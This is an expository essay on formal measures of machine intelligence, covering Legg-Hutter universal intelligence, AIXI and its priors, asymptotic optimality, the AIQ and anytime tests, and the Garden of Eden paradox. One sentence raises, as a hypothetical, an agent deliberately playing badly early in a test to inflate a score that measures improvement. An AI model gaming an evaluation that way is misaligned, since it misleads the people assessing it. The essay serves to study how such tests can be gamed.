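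Suppose that an agent has a rival that beats it in some environment. Then the two must act differently after some history. We can build a new environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever to any agent that takes the first agent's action, and 0 forever to any other. The rival does worse there, so it isn't at least as good as the first agent in every environment. The new environment is computable even if the first agent isn't, because its program needs to contain only one finite history and one action.

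Here the agent faces the same irreversible choice, but later in its life. Any behaviour, however foolish, is best in some environment that rewards exactly that behaviour. We therefore need to weight the environments to say that one agent is generally better than another, and anything arbitrary in the weights affects the ranking.

### A table of ninety actions

Discounting is a problem in addition to the choice of reference machine, because it lets an agent that learns nothing score almost the same as one that learns. If two agents act alike for the first k cycles, their expected rewards in those cycles are the same. Their values can differ by at most the share of the total weight on later cycles, which is γ^k under geometric discounting. This bound holds in every environment, so their scores over all environments also differ by at most γ^k, whatever the reference machine.

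At γ = 0.95, γ⁹⁰ is about 0.0099. We can therefore store an agent's actions for the first 90 cycles in a table and then repeat one arbitrary action forever. This new agent scores within 0.01 of the original in any universal mixture. The table below gives the number of cycles needed for other discounts.

| Discount | Cycles needed to copy any score to within 0.01 |
|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | 44 |
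| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 90 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 459 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.999 | 4,603 |
| Quadratic | 99 |

Such a table would be far too large to build, because it needs an action for every history the agent might meet. Even if the environment can send only two different signals per cycle, 90 cycles require more than 10²⁷ entries. The table's size doesn't affect the argument, which is about what the measure rewards. A finite table is computable even if it records the actions of AIXI, which is itself incomputable. Leike and Hutter use this fact to prove that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, although none can equal it.

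At γ = 0.95, whatever an agent discovers after cycle 90 can change its score by at most 0.01, which is a serious flaw in a measure meant to reward continued learning. The explorer that earned 0.2 per cycle for 80 cycles and 1.0 per cycle from then on has a value of about 0.213. A copy that earned nothing after cycle 90 would still have a value of about 0.203. Even under quadratic discounting, whose horizon grows, a table of only 99 cycles is enough to determine the score to within 0.01.

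In Legg and Hutter's original measure, no single table length works for all agents, since some environments give reward only after a very long time. But each agent's expected total reward is at most 1, so the part it collects after a late enough step is negligible. For any given agent, a long enough table can therefore score at most 0.01 below it. Bounding the total reward makes the necessary table longer for some agents but doesn't remove the problem.

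Hibbard suggests measuring an agent's value from a later cycle, or even in the limit, because an agent needs time to learn an unfamiliar environment. But learning quickly is also part of intelligence, and a score that starts at the first cycle rewards it. Hibbard points out that lucky early actions in a few simple environments may count for more than good decisions in hard ones. If every environment uses the same time weights, even the best agents will earn almost nothing in very complex environments, because they learn what to do too late. Hibbard therefore thinks it would make sense to give agents more time in complex environments.

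### Looking for a natural reference machine

Leike and Hutter call the machines behind their bad priors unnatural, but a natural machine is hard to define. Markus Müller imagined machines simulating one another at random, with shorter compilers more likely, and looked for a stable distribution over machines, but none exists. Another proposal is to choose a symmetric machine, on which an agent that acts at random scores 1/2.

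A more direct idea is to require short compilers in both directions between the chosen machine and some standard one, so that the chosen machine can't have very short programs for very strange environments. This works against the indifference prior, because Leike and Hutter's compiler for running the standard machine's programs needs m extra bits. But for the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, the same compiler needs only seven extra bits. The compiler in the other direction has to describe π and ε, plus some fixed overhead, and a policy like "always press the first button" has a short description. A limit on compiler length is therefore weak protection against simple dogmas. Leike and Hutter add that someone still has to choose the standard machine.

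Leike's thesis includes a prior that avoids such limits even more easily. It targets AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI that runs only programs whose claims about their own value it can prove. Leike modifies a machine to also run a background calculation that never stops, though the proof system can't prove this. Because the machine would output a false claim if the calculation stopped, AIXItl can't verify any program and has nothing to run. The new machine gives the same results as the old one, and running the old machine's programs on it takes no extra bits.

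### Optimality in the long run

Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's problem to a lack of time. An agent that discounts future rewards has to start earning them early, before it knows much, so it relies on its prior. It then explores too little to correct the prior's mistakes. We could instead require an agent to eventually act optimally in every environment, whatever its prior.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of this requirement. Both use the gap, after each history, between the best value still achievable and the agent's value from then on. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if this gap goes to 0 with probability 1 in every environment of the class, and *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of the gap over time does.

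Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets the weaker requirement in all computable environments, but Laurent Orseau proved that it doesn't. In the proof, as Leike's thesis describes it, one action gives a reward of 1/2 and another leads down a long path with no reward. AIXI eventually stops exploring the path because it rates its current strategy as good enough. If the path later starts leading to a reward of 1, AIXI never observes the change, and the gap stays at 1/2.

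Other agents explore more. *Thompson sampling* draws one environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment over an effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike proves that the expected gap for Thompson sampling goes to 0 for any discount with a finite sum. Lattimore's BayesExp explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn enough from them. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

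Such agents must keep exploring forever, because the environment might change after they stop, and each exploration must last a full effective horizon. Under quadratic discounting, the horizon is as long as the agent's age, so each exploration takes up a substantial part of its life. Leike's thesis reports that no deterministic agent can then be even weakly asymptotically optimal. Quadratic discounting fixed insufficient exploration in the bandit example, but it makes this form of optimality harder to achieve.

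More exploration can also lower an agent's universal intelligence. In another of Leike's examples, the agent faces one of n bandit problems. In each, the first option gives a reward of 1 − ε, one other option gives 1, and the rest give 0. The agent doesn't know which option gives 1. The Bayes-optimal agent takes the first option and loses ε per cycle, while Thompson sampling tries about n/2 options before it finds the best one. With n = 100 and ε = 0.01, the Bayes-optimal agent loses a total of 1 over 100 cycles, and Thompson sampling loses about 50.

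### Traps and dangerous exploration

Asymptotic optimality doesn't distinguish between the two options in the original irreversible choice. An agent that chose β gets 0 for ever, but no agent in its position could do better, so its gap is 0, the same as for the agent that chose α. Both act optimally from the second cycle onwards, although one scored above 0.999 and the other below 0.001. *AIXIjs* (2017) makes the same point about traps in general, and concludes that asymptotic optimality isn't a particularly good measure in general environments.

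The requirement can also force an agent into traps, because an unexplored trap might contain something valuable. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that if a strongly asymptotically optimal agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1, then with probability 1 every event either happens to the agent or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible once the agent has no further recognisable opportunities to bring it about. Applied to the agent's own destruction, the result implies that the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose many of its abilities before it could no longer harm itself.

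We could instead measure *regret*, the total reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for its environment. Unlike asymptotic optimality, regret counts the reward lost to a trap. But there is a second environment in which α and β swap roles, so that β leads to a reward of 1 for ever. Any first action gives the agent the largest possible regret in one of the two environments. If they had equal weights, every agent would get the same score from the pair. The 0.999 environment therefore tests whether an agent's first action matches the scorer's weights, which has little to do with ability.

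Leike shows that the average regret per cycle of asymptotically optimal agents goes to 0 if mistakes are recoverable and the discount's horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Mistakes are recoverable if switching to the best policy at a late stage still recovers nearly all the value. A fixed γ satisfies the horizon condition, but it makes recoverability a very strong assumption, because the agent always has to recover within the same short horizon. An irreversible first choice violates the recoverability condition under any discount.

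### Results from 2025 and 2026

Guarantees that don't depend on a prior are still hard to prove for such general agents, as Wyeth and Hutter note. Recent papers mostly add assumptions or prove weaker guarantees.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions as well as their environment. It assumes a *grain of truth*, meaning that the agent's prior gives some weight to a correct description of itself and its surroundings. The agent's predictions then converge to the true probabilities, and interacting agents end up choosing nearly the best response to their own beliefs. This is a useful result about prediction, but it doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because AIXI with a dogmatic prior also responds perfectly to its beliefs and can still behave badly.

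*A Model-Free Universal AI*, published in February 2026, gets closer to an objective guarantee. It presents AIQI, the first agent without a model of its environment to be proven near-optimal in general environments. AIQI directly predicts the discounted reward it will collect over the next H cycles after each possible action, based on the returns from its earlier actions. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small fixed probability τ it acts at random.

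The main theorem is that AIQI's gap eventually stays below any chosen tolerance, with probability 1. It assumes a grain of truth about AIQI's own returns. This requirement is circular because the returns depend on AIQI's behaviour, which depends on its predictions. Kim and Lee's paper satisfies it with a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that can answer questions about programs that consult it. They also use their method to prove a similar result for a version of Self-AIXI, an earlier agent whose proof had relied on unjustified assumptions.

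Under the theorem's conditions, with γ = 0.95 and a tolerance of 0.1, AIQI has to look 149 cycles ahead and can explore by acting at random once every 2,000 cycles. If there are two actions, it takes each of them at random about once every 4,000 cycles, forever. If one of them were always available and always fatal, AIQI would almost certainly take it eventually. The theorem would still hold, because no action after death could earn the agent more reward.

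Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, avoid dangerous exploration by leaving exploration to one or more trusted mentors, as Cohen and colleagues did in 2020. Their agent is a version of AIXI that has only seen rewards between 0 and 1 but assigns some probability to a very low reward, −L. It therefore has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. As with the dogmatic prior, the possibility of a terrible outcome keeps the agent to familiar behaviour, but here the designers intend that effect.

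Mentors also take over at random, with a probability of t^(−1/3) in cycle t, so that the agent can learn from them. At γ = 0.95, a mentor would be in control about a third of the time after a million cycles, and about 6% of the time after a billion. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor in almost all cycles. They also prove that, if L is large enough, the agent never brings about a simple kind of event by its own choice before a mentor has done so. The required L doubles with each extra bit needed to describe the event, and also depends on a constant determined by the reference machine.

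In the environment with the irreversible choice, a large enough L leaves the first action to a mentor, who may know that α is the right one. The agent still can't work out which action is right. The method isn't computable, and it treats good and bad surprises alike. If the mentors can't reach superhuman performance, the agent may not be able to either.

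## The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient and other finite tests

Although nobody can compute universal intelligence exactly, Shane Legg and Joel Veness turned it into a test that runs on an ordinary computer. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, they chose one simple reference machine, sampled environments from it at random, and let each agent act for a fixed number of cycles. They call the resulting score the *Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient*, or AIQ.

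### How the test works

The test never calculates K. It generates random bits until they form a complete program, and uses that program as an environment. A program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so a plain average over N sampled programs already gives simple environments more weight:

AIQ = (1/N) Σ V̂

V̂ is the agent's reward from one trial with one program, which the test reports per cycle. Sampling programs saves much of the computation needed to find their complexity. An earlier test, the C-test, had to run over 2 trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

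The reference machine is BF, a tiny programming language with eight symbols for moving along a tape, changing the number in a cell, reading, writing and looping. Legg and Veness added a symbol that writes a random value, so environments can involve chance. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's latest actions and writes a reward followed by an observation, and the test rescales the reward to between −100 and +100. The test discards programs that take more than 1,000 steps in any cycle, and those that lack an instruction to read or to write. One bit in each program determines whether the test reverses the sign of its rewards, so an agent that acts at random scores 0 on average.

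Legg and Veness couldn't keep the bound on total reward, because there is no practical way to know whether a random program will satisfy it. They considered geometric discounting, which would let them stop a trial once the remaining weight was negligible. But it gives the least weight to the later cycles, when the agent has probably learned the most. At γ = 0.999, they could stop after 4,603 cycles with 1% of the weight left, but the second half of the trial would carry only 9%. They therefore counted all cycles equally and fixed the trial length.

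The length of the trial now determines how much later rewards affect the score, as γ did. For example, the explorer outscores the quick learner only in trials longer than 640 cycles.

A random sample of environments also introduces error, and slow agents make large samples expensive. Legg and Veness reduce the error in several ways:

- They sort programs into groups by features such as length, and sample more from the groups where an agent's results vary most. Each group keeps its true weight in the average. This made the test about four times as efficient.
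- They give two agents the same programs, so that neither gets an easier sample. If the agents' results tend to rise and fall together, the difference between their scores varies less.
- They run each program twice, with normal and reversed rewards. This usually improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5, except for the random agent, whose two results nearly cancel.

### How the agents ranked

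Legg and Veness tested six agents. The Random agent acts at random, and Freq usually picks the action with the highest average reward so far, ignoring observations. Three agents use Q-learning. Q(0) is the basic version, Q(λ) also credits earlier actions for a reward, and HLQ(λ) does the same while adjusting its own learning rate. MC-AIXI is a computable approximation of AIXI that plans by simulating possible futures.

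In trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in that order, from Random at 0 to MC-AIXI at the top. In shorter trials all the learners scored lower, but only MC-AIXI moved relative to the others. It resembles the explorer because it learns a more complex model of its environment, which takes longer. Legg and Veness tried and failed to modify it to do equally well in shorter trials. They also tried discounting, and the results matched those of shorter trials.

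In *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, Vadinský (2016) repeated the experiment with new samples of programs. The table shows how much each agent's best score differed from the original.

| Agent | 1,000 cycles | 10,000 cycles | 100,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| Q(0) | 0.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 |
| Q(λ) | −0.3 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| MC-AIXI | +3.5 | −0.1 | −4.3 |

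The margins of error are about 1.9 points for MC-AIXI and 0.7 for the other agents. Ranked by their highest scores, the agents are still in the original order, but MC-AIXI gained about 8 points less from longer trials than it had in the original. Vadinský didn't know which settings Legg and Veness had used for MC-AIXI, and the settings affect its score a lot. In the longest trials, 840 versions of MC-AIXI had an average AIQ of 47.5. Versions that planned only one cycle ahead averaged 39.8, and those that planned two to five cycles ahead averaged 49.5. The worst group of settings averaged 26.8 and the best 51.9. Tuning one agent more carefully than another can therefore change their ranking.

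The number of available symbols determines how many actions the agent can choose from, and the two experiments differ on how much it affects the results. Legg and Veness reported similar results with 2, 5, 10 and 20 symbols. Vadinský found that the ranking changed and that every learner except Freq scored lower with more actions, possibly because the settings suited five symbols. In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), Vadinský considers the test reliable overall but suspects that its environments are too simple, because the differences between agents are small. Vadinský's review from the same year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, still calls AIQ the most suitable practical test available.

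Later results fit this suspicion. Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, tested two deep reinforcement learning methods, PPO and the simpler VPG. Given enough training time, both reached about the same maximum score as classical Q-learning, but short trials produced large differences. PPO can handle far more complicated tasks than a table of values, so the tie probably reflects the use of small BF programs as tests more than the agents' abilities. Vadinský and Dvorák (2025), in *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, extended the work to Q-learning with neural networks.

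### A test that can stop at any time

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, wanted a test for people, animals and machines of any speed, which an examiner could stop at any time and still get a score. They criticise Legg and Hutter's bounded total because most of it usually goes to the first few cycles, which forces agents to hurry. But if rewards are positive and have no such bound, even a random agent's total grows with the length of the test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore drop the bound and use the average reward per cycle. (With the bound, the average over n cycles could be at most 1/n, and would shrink to nothing in a long test.)

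They also let rewards range from −1 to 1 and require every environment to be *balanced*, meaning that a random agent can expect a reward of 0, so a positive score means that the agent did better than chance. In one of their examples, a white ball and a black ball lie in two of three cells, and a robot chooses a cell by pressing one of three buttons. It gets +1 if the cell holds the white ball, −1 if it holds the black ball and 0 if it is empty. The white ball is in the first cell half of the time and the black ball never is, so always pressing the first button earns 0.5 on average. Always pressing the second or the third earns −0.25, and pressing at random earns 0.

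A further condition is that the agent's actions must always be able to affect its rewards within a set number of steps. This rules out the environment whose first action fixes all later rewards. An agent may still make a mistake it can't undo, as long as its later actions can still affect its rewards.

If each session lasts a fixed time, adding up rewards favours an agent that acts very fast and only slightly better than chance. Averaging reward per action fixes this, but then an agent can act at random until it happens to be ahead, and stop. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore ignore more of the recent actions the longer an agent waits. If it takes 10 actions in the first half of a session and then stops, only the first 5 count. If it stops almost immediately, none count and it scores 0.

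The full test adapts to the agent. It starts with the simplest environments and a session of one microsecond, and each session lasts 50% longer than the one before. A perfect reward of 1 raises the complexity of the next environment by half, and a reward of −1 cuts it by half. Adjusting complexity this way avoids weighting environments by 2^(−K). Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that with those weights, about 16 very simple environments would carry 95% of the total weight.

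However, the final score is the average over all environments, including those that ended before a slow agent could act. After about 21 minutes the test has used 50 environments, and 35 of them lasted less than a second. A person who needs at least a second to act and averages 0.5 in the other 15 scores 0.15, while a program that averages 0.5 in all of them scores 0.5. The person would need about 49 days of testing to reach 0.25. If examiners know who is taking the test, they can start with longer sessions, but then they are choosing a time scale to suit the agent, which the test was meant to avoid.

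### People against Q-learning

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried a simplified version of the test, without adaptation or speed scoring. They compared Q-learning with 20 students and staff, aged 20 to 50, from a university department. Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, explains that the aim was to check the test itself by seeing whether it reproduced the expected difference between people and a simple algorithm.

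Each player moved between coloured squares in seven environments, which had 3 to 9 squares and lasted 20 to 80 steps. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved in repeating patterns and left positive and negative rewards respectively. The player could see both but had to work out which was which. The symbols had no obvious meaning, so that people couldn't use what they already knew about symbols such as the skull and crossbones.

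Q-learning averaged a reward of 0.259 per step and the people averaged 0.237, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.51). Both did worse when the characters' patterns were more complex. The researchers had chosen the best of 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning, including a discount factor of 0.35. That discount factor gave Q-learning an effective horizon of about 1.5 steps, although the test counted all steps equally.

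Insa-Cabrera and colleagues conclude that the test isn't general enough and that the result doesn't reflect the real difference in intelligence. They mainly blame the choice of environments, because a universal distribution favours very simple patterns and leaves little room for rich interaction. They would prefer environments that reward social skills and building on earlier knowledge. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) says that the prototype may well be universal but "does not measure intelligence properly".

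Another explanation, from Legg and Veness, is that the environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people. But both groups judged their tests by what they already believed about the agents. Legg and Veness had taken an expected ranking as a sign that AIQ works, and Insa-Cabrera and colleagues took an unexpected one as a sign that their prototype doesn't. That is reasonable when comparing people with Q-learning, but it won't help rank two agents when nobody knows which is more intelligent.

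### Are the rewards comparable?

All these tests add or average rewards from different environments, which makes sense only if a reward of 0.5 means the same thing in each. Suppose two agents earn the following rewards.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| First environment | 0.9 | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 |
| Second environment | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Total if the first environment pays half as much | 0.65 | 0.75 |

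Halving the first environment's rewards puts B ahead, although both agents behave as before and A is still better in that environment. B overtakes A once those rewards fall below 75% of their original values. In universal intelligence, halving an environment's rewards has the same effect on the ranking as adding one bit to its complexity.

Legg and Hutter limit each environment's total reward to 1, but the highest total an agent can achieve may be lower. In their alternation environment, even the best agent collects just 0.25, so the environment counts for less than its weight suggests. AIQ limits each reward to between −100 and +100, but an environment program may use only a small part of that range. Reversing the signs of rewards in half of the trials cancels rewards that don't depend on the agent's actions, but it doesn't make the remaining differences comparable across programs.

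The anytime test sets a random agent's score to 0 in every environment. This fixes the zero point but not the size of a unit, because halving all the rewards in an environment leaves the random agent's score at 0. Giving the random agent 0 and the best possible agent 1 would fix both. But we can rarely work out what the best agent would earn, and this method would exaggerate trivial differences. If a random agent earned 0.50 and the best agent 0.51, the gap would grow a hundredfold. Counting the environments in which each agent wins would require no common scale, but agents A and B would tie.

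The scale in AIQ can be defended because the same random program determines how likely an environment is and how large its rewards are. Someone who accepts BF as the reference machine therefore doesn't have to make a second arbitrary choice to set the scale. Designers who pick a test's environments by hand can't use this defence, and have to explain why success in one environment should count as much as success in another.

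### Computation and prior experience

A score based on reward does not depend on how the agent chose its actions. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, point out that two agents with identical behaviour have the same universal intelligence, even if one needs so much computing time that it would never act in practice. Legg and Hutter deliberately left out efficiency, which they consider important but not part of the definition of intelligence. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that an exhaustive search might then count as intelligent, which would make building intelligent systems seem easier than it is.

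Dividing reward by computing time is a poor solution, because an agent that earns 0.1 with one unit of computing would beat an agent that earns 0.9 with ten. Schaul and colleagues instead give each agent a limited amount of time and prefer environments that keep running while it computes, so that deciding slowly reduces its reward. This works well for a task with a natural speed, such as driving, but someone has to choose how fast an abstract environment runs.

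Prior experience is harder to deal with. If the explorer had gone through its 80 bad cycles before the test began, its value at γ = 0.95 would be 1.0 instead of 0.21. The score doesn't show whether an agent learned quickly or was already trained. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its experience and built-in knowledge. In his ARC puzzles, described in Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*, the solver must deduce a hidden rule and apply it to a new grid. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, tests AI agents with video games. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, also avoids questions based on human knowledge, but it returns to the mathematics behind Kolmogorov complexity and tests how well AI models compress and predict.

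Experiments with trained agents support Chollet's concern. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) studied agents and people on simplified Atari games. They conclude that deep reinforcement learning agents can't adapt to changes without further training, despite impressive results on many tasks. A high score in the original game is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would handle a new one.

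Defenders of reward-based scores can reply that this is a reason to test agents in more environments, including the simplified games, and that a score counted from the first cycle already favours fast learners. Genewein and colleagues also partly account for experience by comparing a trained model with a version of AIXI that has seen the same data. These replies answer much of the objection, but the score still doesn't fall with the amount of practice a system needed, so one that needed a million practice games can tie with one that needed ten.

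Schaul and colleagues note that if a test measures improvement directly, an agent could get a high score by deliberately playing badly at first. Chollet's proposal is less vulnerable because it takes prior knowledge into account, but that knowledge is difficult to measure in a model trained on a large part of the web.

Schaul and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent decides when to end its learning phase. Rewards from that phase don't count, the environment restarts, and the score is the average over the episodes that follow. The explorer could then practise for 80 cycles and score 1.0, ahead of the quick learner's 0.9. But an agent that needed 80,000 cycles of practice would also score 1.0, as long as it finished an episode before its time ran out.

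## One forbidden action: unequal agents with equal scores

Schaul and colleagues don't count an agent's mistakes during practice against its score. In an environment that never ends, a single mistake can matter far more. If an agent loses everything by making it, all agents with a fixed chance of making it in each cycle get the same score, however small or large that chance is. Alexander and Pedersen (2024), in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, show this with an environment they call the Garden of Eden.

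The agent receives a reward of 1 at the start. The first time it takes the forbidden action, it receives −1, and all other rewards are 0. Its total reward is therefore 1 if it never takes the forbidden action and 0 if it ever does.

Two agents act at random and ignore their observations. In each cycle, one takes the forbidden action with probability 1% and the other with probability 99%. The probability that the 1% agent still has its reward after n actions is 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% after 10 actions, 37% after 100 and 0.004% after 1,000. For the 99% agent, the probability is 1% after one action. Both probabilities approach 0 as n grows, so both agents have an expected total reward of 0.

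Anyone who needed an agent for this environment for a finite time should choose the 1% agent, even though the agents' expected totals are equal.

### How all other environments cancel

Alexander and Pedersen use a result from *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) to show that the two agents have equal universal intelligence, even though they might earn different rewards elsewhere.

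Alexander and Hutter allow rewards between −1 and 1, and pair each environment with its *dual*, which is identical except that the sign of every reward is reversed. An agent that ignores rewards behaves the same way in both, so if it expects a total of 0.3 in one, it expects −0.3 in the other. The two contributions cancel if the environments have equal weights. A reference machine is *symmetric* if every environment has the same complexity as its dual. On a symmetric machine, every agent that ignores rewards has a universal intelligence of 0.

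Any machine can be made symmetric by requiring each program to start with one of two keywords, the second of which reverses the signs of the rewards. The AIQ test does the same with its sign bit. Reversing signs keeps a bounded total reward bounded, unlike replacing r with 1 − r, as *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* does.

Alexander and Hutter think that 0 is the right score for such an agent, since its lucky results in one environment are unlucky in the dual. An agent that pursues punishment as skilfully as another pursues reward gets the negative of the other's score. The absolute value might be a better measure of intelligence, since someone who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test presumably knows the answers, but they leave this open.

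On a fully symmetric machine, it isn't surprising that the 1% and 99% agents tie, because even an agent that never takes the forbidden action scores 0. Alexander and Pedersen therefore break the symmetry in one place. On their machine, the program "1" runs the Garden of Eden and "01" runs its dual. Programs for everything else consist of "001" followed by a program for a symmetric machine. The Garden has a weight of 1/2 and its dual has a weight of 1/4, while all other environments still cancel. The universal intelligence of an agent that ignores rewards is then

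(1/2 − 1/4) × its expected total in the Garden.

An agent that never takes the forbidden action scores 0.25. The 1% agent and the 99% agent both score 0.

This calculation doesn't apply to an agent that learns from its rewards, because its results in an environment and its dual needn't be opposites.

### What a discount would preserve

Suppose that the first reward counts in full and that each later reward is multiplied by γ for every cycle of delay. An agent with error probability q first takes the forbidden action on its i-th action with probability q(1−q)^(i−1), and then loses γ^i. Its expected discounted sum is

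1 − Σ γ^i q(1−q)^(i−1) = (1−γ)/(1−(1−q)γ)

| γ | 1% agent | 99% agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 17 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 0.091 | 0.0010 | 90 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0099 | 0.00010 | 98 |

As γ approaches 1, both scores approach 0, but their ratio approaches 99. This is also the ratio of the agents' average times until the first forbidden action, which are 100 actions and about 1.01. Without a discount, we have only the limits of the scores, which are both 0, so we can't tell from them which agent is better.

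If γ is the chance of surviving each cycle, the formula gives the probability that the agent's life ends before it takes the forbidden action. At γ = 0.95, the 1% agent has an 84% chance of keeping its reward for life. The same formula applies to the earlier agent with a one-in-10,000 chance of pressing a fatal button.

The other environments still cancel under discounting, because an agent that ignores rewards also earns opposite discounted sums in an environment and its dual. On Alexander and Pedersen's machine, the two agents would score about 0.21 and 0.01 at γ = 0.95.

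### Scores with infinitesimals

Alexander and Pedersen prefer to keep every reward at full weight and change the number system. The *hyperreal numbers* extend the real numbers with infinite numbers and with *infinitesimals*, which are nonzero but closer to 0 than any ordinary fraction.

Their score uses the whole list of an agent's expected totals after 1, 2, 3 and more actions, while the original measure uses only the list's limit. In the Garden, the 1% agent's list starts 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and the 99% agent's starts 0.01, 0.0001, 0.000001. The 1% agent gets the higher score because its expected total is higher after any number of actions. Both scores are positive infinitesimals.

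Lists are harder to compare when each is ahead at some lengths. We can treat the lengths as voters, each voting for the agent that is ahead at that point, but we then need a rule that says which sets of voters are *decisive*, meaning that their votes are enough to win. Alexander and Pedersen use four conditions:

- The empty set is not decisive.
- Any set that contains a decisive set is also decisive.
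- If we divide the voters into two groups, one of the groups is decisive.
- If two sets are decisive, the voters they have in common are also decisive.

The last condition keeps comparisons consistent. If one decisive set puts A above B and another puts B above C, then the voters in both sets put A above C, and A should beat C. An ordinary election can't reasonably impose this condition, because two majorities may share only a few voters, so its results can be inconsistent. If three voters rank the candidates A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

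A collection of decisive sets that meets all four conditions is an *ultrafilter*. One way to get one is to appoint a dictator and call every set that includes the dictator decisive. An ultrafilter without a dictator is called *free*. Free ultrafilters don't exist for a finite number of voters. If no single voter were decisive, then for each voter the set of all the others would be decisive. By the fourth condition, the set of voters common to all these sets would also be decisive, but that set is empty. This argument fails with infinitely many voters, because we can apply the fourth condition only a finite number of times. Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters then exist, but that nobody can construct one explicitly. In a free ultrafilter no finite set is decisive, so the first million entries of a list can never settle a comparison.

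Alexander and Pedersen prove that the hyperreal score differs from the ordinary one by less than any positive real number, so it can break ties but never reverse a ranking. They exclude some environments because the expected total must stay between −1 and 1 after every cycle, not just in the limit. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) also uses hyperreal numbers, to compare endless streams of utility without discounting.

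However, the new score ranks some of the tied agents in the wrong order. Consider an agent that behaves perfectly for a million actions and then takes the forbidden one. Its list is a million 1s followed by 0s forever, so its hyperreal score is exactly 0. The 99% agent's list never reaches 0, so it scores higher, although it will probably lose its reward on its first action. Alexander and Pedersen argue that the ordinary score misleads someone who needs an agent for a finite but unspecified time, but their own score would mislead that person here too.

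The choice of ultrafilter can also determine which of two agents scores higher. Suppose the first agent takes the forbidden action with probability 1/2 in the first cycle, 3/4 in each later odd cycle, and never in an even cycle. Its list is 1/2, 1/2, 1/8, 1/8, .... The second agent takes the action with probability 3/4 in each even cycle and never in an odd cycle, so its list is 1, 1/4, 1/4, 1/16, .... The second agent is ahead at odd lengths and the first at even lengths. The second therefore scores higher if the ultrafilter makes the odd numbers decisive, and the first does if it makes the even numbers decisive. Nothing about intelligence determines which of these ultrafilters to choose.

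### Objections to the paradox and the remedy

One could deny the paradox because both agents will eventually take the forbidden action with probability 1. Alexander and Pedersen reply that an event with probability 1 isn't quite certain. Suppose both agents use the same random number between 0 and 1 in each cycle. The 1% agent takes the forbidden action if the number is below 0.01, and the 99% agent does so if it is below 0.99. For any sequence of numbers where the 99% agent never takes the action, the 1% agent never does either, but there are many sequences where only the 1% agent avoids it forever. They add that nobody runs an agent forever.

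Another objection is that the reference machine is too contrived. They conjecture that more familiar machines have similar paradoxes, which are hard to find because the sum over environments is intractable. Part of their result holds on every machine, because the Garden always contributes 0 to both agents' scores. But other environments can usually give the two agents different scores, and it takes a special machine to make these differences cancel. For example, if the action is forbidden only for the first 100 cycles, the 1% agent has an expected total of 0.37 and the 99% agent has almost 0.

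The 1% agent's advantage also depends on the machine. Alexander and Hutter include an exercise on machines that treat all actions alike, so that renaming the actions doesn't change an environment's complexity. On such a machine, a Garden that forbids the other action has the same weight as the original. The two agents are mirror images, so they should tie, with or without a discount. The tie is a mistake only if we care about one particular forbidden action.

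Alexander and Pedersen also consider the complaint that nobody can calculate a score that depends on a free ultrafilter. They answer that nobody can calculate universal intelligence either. Long simulations would show the 1% agent ahead, which agrees with the hyperreal score, not the tie. This reply is fair for these two agents, but simulations wouldn't help with the pair that alternates.

Their reply on discounting is weaker. They accept that a discount factor would remove the paradox and that one could take this as evidence for discounting, but they point out that Legg and Hutter had good reasons not to use one, mainly that any choice of γ favours some time scale. Here, though, the 1% agent scores higher at every γ between 0 and 1, so we don't have to choose a particular γ to rank the agents.

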